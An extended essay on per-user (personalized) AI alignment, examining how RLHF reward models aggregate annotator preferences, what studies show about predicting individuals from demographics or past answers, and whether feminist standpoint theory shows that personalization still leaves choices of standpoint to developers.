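# Whether aligning an AI system to each user removes the need to choose standpoints

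## Per-user alignment, standpoints and the choice between them

AI alignment means getting AI systems to behave in line with what people intend and value. In per-user alignment, developers fit a system's behaviour to the preferences or values of each user rather than to those of people in general. Researchers also call this personalized or individualistic alignment.

Per-user alignment is appealing partly for practical reasons, since some users want three-line answers and others want three pages. Its appeal is also political. People disagree about how an AI system should talk about religion, immigration or money, partly because they have different positions in society. A developer who trains one system for everyone has to settle those disagreements somehow, but giving each user a differently behaving system seems to avoid this. Whether it does depends on how developers build such a system,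 so it helps to start with the ordinary method that per-user alignment is meant to replace.

### How one score comes to stand for everybody

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it further on human judgements, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into three stages. First, annotators, many of them crowd workers, compare alternative answers to a prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on those marks until it can score answers that no annotator has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly.

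The reward model is usually based on the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of about 1.4 points means 80%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Because r depends only on the prompt and the answer, training treats disagreement between two annotators who want different things the same way as inconsistency in one annotator's choices.

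That does little harm where people mostly agree. Where they don't, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, fitting the scores stops being mere estimation and becomes aggregation: it combines many people's preferences into one target for the system. Some rule has to do the combining, even if nobody picked it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the rule is in effect the Borda count, an old voting method that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its rivals, has to match the win rate in the data, and the predicted rate rises whenever the score does. So ranking by score and ranking by average win rate come to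 the same thing. (The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score that can vary freely for each answer. Real reward models only approximate this.)

An invented example shows how the result depends on the rule. A hundred annotators judge a blunt, a balanced and a very cautious answer to a request for career advice. Sixty rank them, from best to worst, as blunt, balanced, cautious, and the other forty rank them as balanced, cautious, blunt.

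| Answer | Average win rate against the other two | Head-to-head majorities won |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60% | 2 |
| Balanced | 70% | 1 |
| Cautious | 20% | 0 |

The Borda count picks the balanced answer, though sixty people out of a hundred prefer the blunt one. Critics usually complain that Borda favours what everyone can tolerate. But many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority winner and discard the vote split, and Halpern and colleagues note that this step turns the rule into the Copeland rule, which counts majorities won. The blunt answer then wins, so what looked like data cleaning has changed the system's behaviour, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same. The sixty could also have won under Borda by lying and all ranking the balanced answer last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that annotators do have this kind of incentive to misreport.

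Comparisons also fail to capture how strongly people need something. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Asked whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, most say they would rather see something else. Because each comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them, the richer students' mild preference overrides the poorer students' pressing need.

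The last stage of training can make this worse. In the textbook version, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose 80% of customers vote against the grant information, and the model offered it half the time before this stage. After training with β at 1, the model offers it one time in five, which matches the vote, but with β at 3 it offers it only one time in 65.

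Even a perfectly fair voting rule would not help people who have no vote. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that a few thousand annotators supply the preferences for systems with billions of users, and that current datasets draw mostly on English-speaking, Western, educated people. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues call it the "tyranny of the crowd worker" when annotators, or whoever writes their guidelines, decide what counts as aligned.

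### Preferences, perspectives and standpoints

So far "what people want" has covered several different things. A preference is one person's ranking of one thing above another, which she states or her choices suggest. A perspective is how things look to her from her place in society. In an example by Terri Elliot, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while another, in a wheelchair, sees a stack of stairs and no ramp, and neither has to think to see it that way.

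A standpoint is a critical understanding of how power shapes a social position, and people reach it through shared reflection and struggle. If the wheelchair user compares notes with others, campaigns with them, and comes to see the stairs as somebody's decision about whom the building was for, she has gained a standpoint that she would not have reached just by looking at the stairs. Her preference, meanwhile, might just be for the side door. A system could learn that preference perfectly without learning her social position or her standpoint.

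Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, bring this tradition to AI and set out the claims its defenders share. The first is that what people are in a position to know depends on their social situation. The second is that a standpoint has to be achieved, so members of a marginalized group do not have its standpoint automatically, and outsiders can sometimes acquire it by joining in the work of achieving it. The third is that people who have such a standpoint often know more about certain subjects, especially how the arrangements that disadvantage the group operate. If the third claim is right, outvoting a standpoint reduces accuracy as well as fairness, for example when one annotator recognises a slur and is outvoted by nine who miss it.

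Alignment research mostly works with the thinnest of these notions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of the field's papers, found that 82% of them treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and that most approach values individually rather than collectively. This substitution hides many differences in what people mean by the same value. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models, and found that nearly everyone endorses truthfulness but people have quite different ideas of what makes something true.

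A choice of standpoint is any design decision that makes a system fit the understanding of people in one social position better than that of people in another. The Pell Grant assistant reflects such a choice, although no one at the imaginary company made it deliberately.

### Too many groups to seat

It would be hard for the company to choose well by asking every relevant group and giving each a fair say, because there are so many groups. People have a gender, an age, an ethnicity, a class, a religion and a state of health all at once, and the combinations matter. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes how such characteristics interact in the judgements of people who rate AI conversations, with effects that no single characteristic explains. Six characteristics with only three values each give 3⁶ = 729 groups, and a seventh would raise the number to 2,187.

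For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built DIVE, a dataset of judgements about how harmful certain AI-generated images are. They crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities to get 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 raters for each. At 23 per group, 729 groups would take 16,767 raters, who would cost about $377,000 at the $22.50 that each DIVE rater received. A large AI company could easily afford that, but would have more trouble finding the people. Even with only three characteristics, Rastogi and colleagues kept to two genders because they could not count on recruiting even numbers for finer divisions on their platform.

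A developer can sometimes get by with fewer, broader groups, but it is hard to know where finer groups matter before asking people. Rastogi and colleagues compared how far members of a group agree with each other with how far they agree with outsiders, so that a value above 1 indicates a group with a view of its own. Black raters overall scored 1.12 and the youngest adults overall scored 1.04, but young Black raters scored 1.39. A panel with one seat for Black people and one for the young would have missed most of what distinguishes young Black raters. East Asian raters aged 44 and over, however, scored 0.83, which gives no sign of a shared view for a delegate to represent. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, only a few of the combinations stood out clearly.

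The characteristics that matter also change with the task. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and to name the parts of their identity that bore on each judgement. The parts they named varied between tasks. The study is small and qualitative, but its result is a problem for any fixed allocation of seats, because a person who judges one text as a parent may judge the next as a migrant. Whoever chooses the six characteristics also decides which differences count, and that is already a choice of standpoint. A delegate may also belong to the right group without having its standpoint, for the reason Fazelpour and Fleisher give.

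Dividing users into ever smaller groups eventually leaves one person in each. The need to choose a standpoint then seems to disappear, because nobody has to represent anyone else. This is the appeal of Gârbacea's proposal. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a single reward model leans towards directness, even for the 40%, whereas a personalized system can give each user the kind of answer they like.

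In *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) express the relation between current training and per-user alignment as a formula. Current training aims for the average of the answers that all users would prefer, while per-user alignment aims for each user's preferred answer without averaging. In the simplest version, a user's preferences are a list of numbers from −1 to 1, one for each dimension, such as length or formality. The system rates a candidate answer on the same dimensions, multiplies each rating by the user's number for that dimension, and adds up the results. The same answer can therefore get opposite scores for two users, and the system does not combine them.

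### Three verdicts

A developer can test the claim that aligning a system to each user removes the choice of standpoint by examining one design step at a time. For a decision that somebody still has to make at that step, the developer asks whether deciding differently would make the system fit one social position's understanding better and another's worse. If it would, the developer asks who makes the decision and whether they say that they are making it. The answers lead to one of three verdicts.

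*Dissolved* means that no such decision remains. Tone and format are the most likely cases. Gârbacea lists them as clearly appropriate to personalize, because they mainly affect the person who asked. If one user gets bullet points and another gets paragraphs, no one has had to decide which is better, and neither user has to accept the other's preference.

Per-user alignment moves the choice of standpoint from the reward model to the rules that limit personalisation, where it is at least visible. Gârbacea also holds that behaviour that affects other people, such as content that harms them, must stay the same for every user. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as harm to others, and people in different social positions will draw that line in different places. She acknowledges this and asks for open deliberation and a way to contest the result.

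The choice of standpoint is *evaded* when someone still makes it but nobody acknowledges doing so. Guan and colleagues warn that a central target for alignment risks imposing its creators' values on all users. Yet their framework places every user's preferences inside universal values (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and uses "ethical principles" to determine the weight of each. They don't identify whose principles these are or who turned them into weights, even though the weight on harmlessness can decide whether a frank question about abortion or drug use gets a frank answer.

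Each verdict applies to a single decision, so one assistant can receive all three. The verdicts don't measure how good a choice is. A moved choice may be better placed than before, and an evaded one may happen to be good, though users have a hard time contesting a decision that nobody admits making.

### A hotel, invented for illustration

A housekeeper and her manager at a hotel use the same AI assistant, which adapts to each of them. The housekeeper asks how to cope with her daily room quota. The assistant has learned that she likes brief, calm advice, so it suggests an order for the rooms and a way to pace herself, and reminds her to take her break. The manager asks for a tighter roster, and the assistant draws one up. Both are satisfied. We consider below what this leaves out.

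## The case for modelling individuals instead of groups

Defenders of per-user alignment would say that the hotel's assistant is working as it should. Their argument, put as strongly as possible, goes like this:

1. Any method of combining many people's preferences into one target imposes value choices.
2. Sorting people into groups and aligning to each group doesn't avoid this, and it stereotypes the people inside the groups.
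3. Developers can now model individuals.
4. So developers should align AI systems to individuals.

Gârbacea argues that personalization is now practical and should replace aggregation. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) add an objection to modelling people by group. They propose "individualistic alignment", in which a system infers each person's values from what that person has said or chosen, without categories fixed in advance.

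### What Arrow's theorem adds

Gârbacea supports the premise about aggregation with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. He proved that no such rule can meet four modest-looking conditions at once:

- The collective ranking is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
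- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of C.

The Borda count, which ordinary reward modelling approximates, breaks the last condition. In the career-advice example, it ranked the balanced answer above the blunt one, by 70% to 60%. If the developer deletes the cautious answer, which was nobody's favourite, the blunt answer wins by 60% to 40%, although no annotator has changed their mind about the other two. Majority voting between pairs avoids this problem but can produce a cycle. If a third of the annotators rank the answers as blunt, balanced, cautious, another third as balanced, cautious, blunt, and the rest as cautious, blunt, balanced, then two-thirds prefer blunt to balanced, two-thirds balanced to cautious,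 and two-thirds cautious to blunt.

Gârbacea concludes that no way of aggregating differing preferences is value-neutral. She uses Arrow's theorem only as a conceptual motivation, acknowledging that its conditions do not transfer directly, because Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options while RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices. This limited use seems about right and is enough for her conclusion, since choosing a rule means choosing which condition to give up, and that can change whose favourite answer wins. But the theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that people should stop making joint decisions, as parliaments have long done despite the same limits.

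Per-user alignment gets around the theorem by making each user a dictator over her own assistant's answers, so there are no other votes to combine. This works as long as the answers concern only her and her preferences don't conflict. Gârbacea considers the objection that people's preferences shift with mood, context and framing. She replies that developers should model the shifts better, treating tastes in communication style as fairly stable and risk tolerance as varying with the situation. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which preference the assistant should serve when a user wants encouragement to quit her job one night and wants to be talked out of it the next morning.

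### What a model does with a demographic profile

Some good recent evidence supports the charge that modelling people as groups stereotypes them. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models predict how 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious attitudes, answered 55 of its questions. They compared predictions when the models had no information about the person, a demographic profile (including age, education, occupation and continent), or a conversation about careers or investments that AI models had generated to fit the profile.

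Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's answers and the person's own, averaged over people. They also measured a "homogenization rate", the share of people in each demographic group whom the model placed closer to the group's median answers than they really were. One randomly chosen member of a group is closer to the median than another about half the time, so a rate well above 50% means that the model makes people look more typical of their group than they are. The table shows four of the seven models.

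| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. To test whether the pull towards the centre came from demographics, the researchers shuffled people among the groups 10,000 times and recalculated the rate. For those five models, the real groups produced a higher rate than chance on all six demographic attributes. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with profiles and still pulled people towards their groups.

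Some of this homogenization is unavoidable. A profile contains nothing about how a person differs from others with the same profile, so a sensible guesser with no other information will guess near the middle of the group. A model that always gave the group's median answers would have a homogenization rate close to 100%, which means the rate partly measures how little a profile contains. Even so, a company that personalizes from a profile is mostly giving the user the answers of other people with that profile.

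Conversations lowered the homogenization rate for all seven models, from 66% to 44% on average, and three of the four models that Zhong and colleagues tried on 80 real conversations also moved measurably away from the group's centre. But GPT-5.1 did not get closer to people's real answers. Its correlation with them after the conversations was 0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments, both lower than the 0.584 it had without any information about the people.

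The objection also applies mainly to systems that represent each group with a single viewpoint. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept demographic groups but used a language model to generate several viewpoints within each. It then combined these to estimate how a country's people would answer a survey question. The estimates were between 8.4% and 26.4% closer to the real distribution of answers than those of an earlier method that modelled whole communities without variation inside them.

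Wu and colleagues still had to decide how much each group should count. They tried weights based on population, equal weights, and weights that favoured small groups. Equal weights, which make a group with 1% of the population count as much as one with 20%, did slightly better overall. Researchers predicting a survey can test that choice against the real answers. But no survey could show whether a developer should use the same weights to decide how an assistant behaves, so that weighting would be a choice of standpoint.

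### How far a group predicts a person

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group information helps once a model has learned from the individual. They used 111,780 judgements by 5,002 American annotators about whether online comments were toxic. They started with a language model that had a separate final layer for each annotator, trained on that person's judgements. They then added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation.

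The shared layers produced no significant improvement. As a control, the researchers assigned annotators to groups at random, and this worked about as well. For women, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model on five tasks, including judgements of politeness, offensiveness and safety. Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions. Giving it the annotator's ID number instead improved them much more, and adding the demographics to the ID number made little further difference.

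The researchers suspected that the model was using demographics to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, those four facts identify her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. The results supported this, since predictions improved mainly for annotators with unique combinations of attributes and showed no consistent gain for people with common ones. When the researchers tested the model on annotators it had never seen, demographics were almost useless, and so were identification numbers. An individual model needs evidence about the individual, which a new user hasn't provided yet.

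The same thing can happen when researchers divide people into finer groups. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) described World Values Survey respondents by eleven characteristics instead of by country alone. Where people with identical profiles answered a question differently, they discarded those answers, so that each remaining profile had one agreed answer. But only about a third of their samples shared a profile with another. The rest were in "groups" of one person, where no disagreement was possible. Their trained model predicted 48.6% of answers for new profiles, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o, even though they had already removed the disagreements from the data.

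However, Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. The 2023 toxicity study looked at one characteristic at a time, so it could have missed patterns among people who share several, such as the young Black raters in the DIVE data. It also covered toxicity in general, and group differences tend to be larger when the text is about the group, for example when gay annotators judge homophobic comments.

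Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, split each person's judgement of a text into three parts: how people in general see it, how people with the same demographic profile differ from that general view, and what is particular to that person. Across three datasets of offensiveness judgements, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people judging the same text.

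Even a share that small can matter. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group find a joke offensive. Group membership then explains only about 1% of the variation, so it hardly helps to predict what one person thinks. Yet a company that shows the joke to 100,000 people from each group will offend 10,000 more people in the first group than in the second. If group membership explains 6.2% of the variation, the gap between two equally large groups is about 25 percentage points.

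Averaging over many people cancels out the peculiarities of individuals but not the difference between groups, because the variance that individuals contribute to the average of n people shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When Wang and colleagues gave existing models demographic information and had them reason about it, the F1 score for individuals rose only from 0.410 to 0.426, and for models they had trained on the task it fell slightly. But the squared error in predicting what share of people would find a text offensive dropped by about a third for the existing models (0.191 to 0.128) and by more than a third for the trained ones (0.120 to 0.075). So a developer who checks only how well a system predicts individuals can mistake a group difference that affects thousands of people for noise.

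### Predicting one person among 93,279

If groups are a poor guide to individuals, the proposal depends on developers being able to model individuals directly. Jiang and colleagues also tested this with the World Values Survey. They turned the answers that 93,279 respondents from more than 70 countries gave to its 253 questions into plain statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". They set aside 800 people, showed a model up to 200 of each person's statements, and asked it to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. They repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions. In the coarser version, the model only had to get the general direction right (secure or not secure), and in the finer version it also had to get the degree right.

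| Method | Coarser statements | Finer statements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% | 49.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% | 56.8% |
| Vote among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% | 66.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% | 67.7% |

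On the coarser statements, knowing 200 of a person's opinions helped GPT-4o more than knowing her demographics, and adding the demographics to the opinions made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't stand in for a person's values. Their results on the finer statements support this less well, because there GPT-4o did better with demographics alone than with 200 opinions.

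GPT-4o did worse in every version than a method that ignores the individual. Always guessing the world's most common answer was right 56.8% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4o with 200 statements.

These results are from 2024, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Zhong et al. and Zhu et al. have since used the same survey with newer models, but on different tasks, so their scores don't show how much better a current model would do on this one. A newer model might well beat the worldwide vote, but I would be more surprised if it did so without any information about how other people tend to answer.

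The two best methods both relied on knowledge of which answers tend to go together. For the vote among similar respondents, the researchers found the people in the survey who had chosen the most statements in common with each of the 800 people, then took the majority answer in that cluster. The trained Llama model did slightly better with far fewer respondents, about 1,600 per question. When the vote was also limited to 1,600 people, it scored only 62.4%. But the Llama model had also learned from other people's answers. Before this training, the same model with the same 200 statements scored 46.2%.

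So individuals were predicted best through people like them. Groups had come back, except that this time an algorithm had found them.

### Groups that nobody named

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, provide some useful evidence on whether this harms the proposal or only the use of named categories such as gender and class. They had a language model read a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model then used the profile to predict the person's other ratings. On their four large datasets, the past ratings predicted best. The value profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings, and demographics usually added very little. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where demographics added more, mostly because of party politics.

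They then replaced the individual profiles with a handful of shared ones and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. On two of the four datasets, eight shared profiles predicted people's ratings roughly as well as individual profiles did. On the other two, the shared profiles helped but lost much more accuracy, so people don't always fall into a few types.

In the political survey, the algorithm was given no information about anyone's politics or demographics, yet one cluster was almost entirely self-described conservatives and another was mostly self-described liberals. In a dataset about toxic chatbot conversations, the clusters did not match any demographic category, and people differed mainly in how easily such language bothered them. An algorithm can therefore find familiar groups as well as groups that demographic categories would miss.

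This mostly answers the complaint about stereotyping. Developers don't have to assume that a sixty-year-old woman thinks what other women her age think, and the system can group her with a twenty-year-old man if the two give similar answers. The proposal's objection to named categories therefore still holds. But the system doesn't build its model of her from her own words alone. Most of what it predicts about her comes from other people's answers, and developers have to make several decisions about those people.

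One choice is whom to include in the data. Jiang and colleagues trained separate models on respondents from each continent, and these usually did best or second best on people from their own continent. A user whose kind of life is rare in the data will be matched with people less like her.

The developer also chooses which questions count towards similarity. In the World Values Survey, Zhong and colleagues found 44 suitable questions about social values and only 6 about economic ones. An algorithm that counts shared answers will group people mainly by their views on family and morality, and much less by their views on wages and property. If those numbers were reversed, it would group the housekeeper with different people. The developer chooses the number of clusters too, and so how small a minority can be before the algorithm merges it into a larger group.

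Choosing the data and the measure of similarity will often mean choosing a standpoint, just as choosing a list of categories does. These choices are also harder to notice. People can object to a form that offers only two genders, but few would think to object to a similarity measure. Sorensen and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since they describe each cluster in ordinary language, and users could in principle read and edit their own profiles. A user could then correct mistakes in her profile, but she couldn't change which topics the system asked about.

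### Better service and the end of choosing

The proposal's defenders can mean by success either that individual models serve users better than a single model for everyone, or that individual models remove the need to choose a standpoint. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that users with unusual preferences get better answers while everyone else's stay as good as before. She cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark that includes tasks such as writing headlines in a particular author's style. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which learning each annotator's judgements worked better than learning the majority's, sometimes from only a few judgements of controversial texts. This is strong support for personalizing style and format.

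The case for modelling individuals is weaker when the system gives advice. Jiang, Sorensen, Orlikowski and their respective colleagues all measured how well a model predicts what people will say, which is only a step towards helping them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that turning a good model of someone's values into good behaviour is a hard problem of its own. Gârbacea argues that people who are happy with today's shared models may not realize how much better a personalized one could be, because they have nothing to compare their current model with. Users of a personalized assistant lack a comparison too, so their satisfaction can't show that its advice helps them.

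The Pareto claim also covers only the people asking the questions. At the hotel, both users are better off if we consider only the answers each received. But the housekeeper will have to work the tighter roster that the assistant drew up for her manager.

None of these authors explicitly makes the second claim, that individual models end the choice of standpoint. Jiang and colleagues come closest. They say their approach avoids predefined categories and represents diversity authentically, and they expect it to be less prone to bias, though they warn that a system can still weigh the evidence about a person unevenly. Gârbacea asks "aligned for whom?" and answers that it should be each user, but she wants some behaviour to stay the same for everybody, so her proposal still requires somebody to choose a standpoint. Orlikowski and colleagues make claims only about prediction. A reader can still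 easily infer the second claim from the rhetoric about honouring individuality.

Sorensen and colleagues offer what may be the best moral argument for it. People don't choose the country they were born in or the economic opportunities open to them, but they can to some extent choose their values. It may therefore be fairer to represent a person by values she endorses on reflection than by a group she never asked to join. (They still want developers to collect demographic data, to check whether a system treats groups fairly.)

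A standpoint theorist would say that this leaves out what matters. The housekeeper didn't choose to be subject to the room quota and may have no settled opinion about it, but she is well placed to find out how it affects people, especially if she talks to the other housekeepers. A system that groups users by the answers they like could easily put her with everyone else who prefers brief, calm advice, possibly including her manager.

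## Deciding what to learn from each user: preferences or standpoints

The methods described so far learn users' answers, such as which response someone picked or which survey statement she agreed with. Standpoint theorists would object that no number of answers adds up to a standpoint. On their account, people don't have standpoints the way they have opinions, so a system can't learn a user's standpoint just by observing her, however closely. If they are right, a developer who decides to learn only preferences leaves standpoints out, however accurately the system models those preferences.

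### What standpoint theorists claim

Philosophers call the three claims about standpoints from Fazelpour and Fleisher the situated knowledge thesis, the achievement thesis and the thesis of epistemic advantage. Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, states the situated knowledge thesis precisely: whether a person is in a position to know some claims depends on social facts about her, as well as on the things philosophers usually consider, such as evidence and reliability. These social facts need not be demographic. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, gives the example of people who work overnight. They face much the same difficulties in Seattle as in Kansas City, whoever employs them, and come to know things about their cities that day workers don't.

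Under the achievement thesis, knowledge of this kind isn't yet a standpoint, because a standpoint has to be achieved through struggle against the dominant way of seeing things. Milanovich explains the difference with a hypothetical case from Toole. A college sends out a survey about accessibility. Elsabeth, who uses a wheelchair, lists what is wrong with the building and how to fix it, while Janie, who doesn't, replies that things seem fine to her. Elsabeth knows more, but Milanovich thinks she doesn't yet have a standpoint, because she learned all this just by moving around the building. She might gain one if she and others worked out why the college treats inaccessible doors as her problem, or if they noticed that trans students also need bathrooms they can safely use and joined forces with them. The survey can collect what Elsabeth already knows about the building, but it can't collect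 an analysis that nobody has made yet.

*Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) illustrates the thesis of epistemic advantage with Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*. Blanche, a Black domestic worker, solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talk in front of her as if she were not there, and she sees what they throw away when she empties their bins. She is good at reading employers because her living depends on it. When she gets stuck, she asks an older woman who hears what other domestic workers have picked up. She also has no stake in believing the family's version of events.

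The novel shows how the advantage is supposed to work, though it is not evidence about real cleaners, and Wylie acknowledges that the advantage has limits. Factory workers may know in great detail how their managers squeeze more work out of them but lack the information to explain why the company moved the factory to their district. People with little power also often have less access to education and records, so they can be well placed to see what an arrangement does but poorly placed to find out what caused it.

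Wylie also gives a real example of how social position can produce useful knowledge even when people haven't achieved a standpoint. Nearly half of the people at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any connection with feminism. Yet researchers in that field, most of them women in a very male discipline, challenged sexist assumptions in almost every area of archaeology. Wylie thinks that being newcomers of the "wrong" gender made them notice questions their colleagues had missed. So a developer would gain something by learning more about users' circumstances.

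### How separate complaints become a shared claim

People usually achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, which the women's movement made famous around 1970. People in a similar position meet, compare their experiences and try to work out what causes them. *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (Haslanger, 2021) analyses how this can turn a private annoyance into a claim on other people.

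It starts with what Haslanger calls a "gut refusal", which is someone not wanting to go along with something. On its own, the refusal is just a preference, and she calls expressing it "whining". A child who doesn't want to go to bed, for example, hasn't given her parents any reason to change her bedtime. A system that learns preferences can learn that a user has such a refusal.

The person then tells others in the same position, because by herself she usually can't tell whether she is doing something wrong, has an unpleasant boss, or is getting the treatment that everyone in her position gets. Many people assume that they are at fault, and may be too ashamed to mention it. Hearing the same story from others is evidence that they are not the problem, and can also give them words they lacked. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black women who began meeting in 1974, discovered that people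 had considered all of them ugly because they were clever, and coined the term "smart-ugly" for it.

After that, the group proposes an explanation and tests it, including against evidence from outside the group. Haslanger insists on this testing because members of a group can talk each other into falsehoods. Anti-vaccine campaigners and neo-Nazis also compare experiences, and they reach explanations that the evidence refutes. The group claims that a practice is unjust only after its explanation has survived testing. Even then, the claim is *pro tanto*, which means that it counts for something but other considerations may outweigh it.

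One of her examples shows how much the complaint can change along the way. In 2019, girls at an American high school found out that some boys had ranked them by looks, with scores to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention, treating the list as one boy's bad behaviour. The next day, forty girls went to the school office to protest that this wasn't enough. The school then held a two-and-a-half-hour meeting, where several girls also described earlier harassment and abuse. Afterwards, the boy responsible said that talking about girls this way was so normal that making a list hadn't seemed so terrible. By then the complaint was about what the school treated as normal, which detention for one boy could not have addressed.

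### Hekman, Collins and the problem of division

In a 1997 article in the journal *Signs*, the political theorist Susan Hekman argued that feminists' attention to differences among women had created a problem for standpoint theory. If Black women and white women have different standpoints, then presumably so do rich and poor Black women. There is no obvious place to stop dividing groups this way before reaching individuals, and by then "the standpoint of women" explains very little. Patricia Hill Collins, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Dorothy Smith, four of the theorists Hekman discussed, wrote replies that were published with the article.

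The same reasoning led from 729 groups of users to one model per user. Hekman saw the endless division into smaller groups as a problem for the theory, but defenders of per-user alignment take it as a reason to skip groups altogether.

In her reply, "Where's the Power?", Collins argued that standpoints concern a group's location in power relations. Two housekeepers may differ in age, religion and country of birth. These differences can affect how hard the quota is for each of them, but the same manager set the same quota for both. They share that relation to the manager however finely a developer divides the housekeepers.

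In a later essay, *Some group matters*, Collins (2003) describes the link between location and standpoint as a chain of possibilities. A group's place in a hierarchy gives its members common challenges, which can lead them to see things in similar ways, which can develop into shared knowledge that influences their political action. Because Black women in the United States are oppressed as a group, she argues, they still need collective strategies as well as individual ones. But she also says the chain was easier to follow when segregation was open and visible, and asks whether appeals to a group standpoint now suppress differences among Black women.

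Wylie noticed that critics kept reducing standpoints to individuals' social locations, and that all four of Hekman's respondents objected. She suggests that the critics couldn't imagine social structures robust enough to shape what people know. Without such structures, it seems that either women's knowledge is fixed by biology or early psychology, which hardly anyone believes, or standpoints break up into countless individual perspectives.

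A system with one record per user makes the same reduction in its database. The record can store that someone is a housekeeper, is 41 and likes short answers, but it has no natural place for the fact that another user sets her quota. A developer could add such relations, but would then have to decide which ones matter. Clustering users with an algorithm doesn't supply them either, because people in a cluster have similar answers but may have nothing else in common.

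Hekman also objected that nobody had explained why starting from the lives of oppressed women should give a more objective account of society. Wylie replies that objectivity is a set of ordinary virtues, such as fitting the evidence in detail, being internally consistent and explaining a lot. Nobody can maximize all of these at once, and which matter most depends on the question. Blanche is the better knower because her account of this murder does well on them. This seems a good answer, but it makes the thesis of epistemic advantage more modest than its reputation suggests. Somebody has to show the advantage topic by topic, so a developer can't adopt a general rule of believing housekeepers over managers.

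### What a preference leaves out

One can doubt that preferences are enough without accepting any standpoint theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the field for treating preferences as basic. A person may rank options out of habit, liking or considered judgement. People construct their rankings from reasons and values, so a system without information about those reasons can't predict how a preference will carry over to a new situation.

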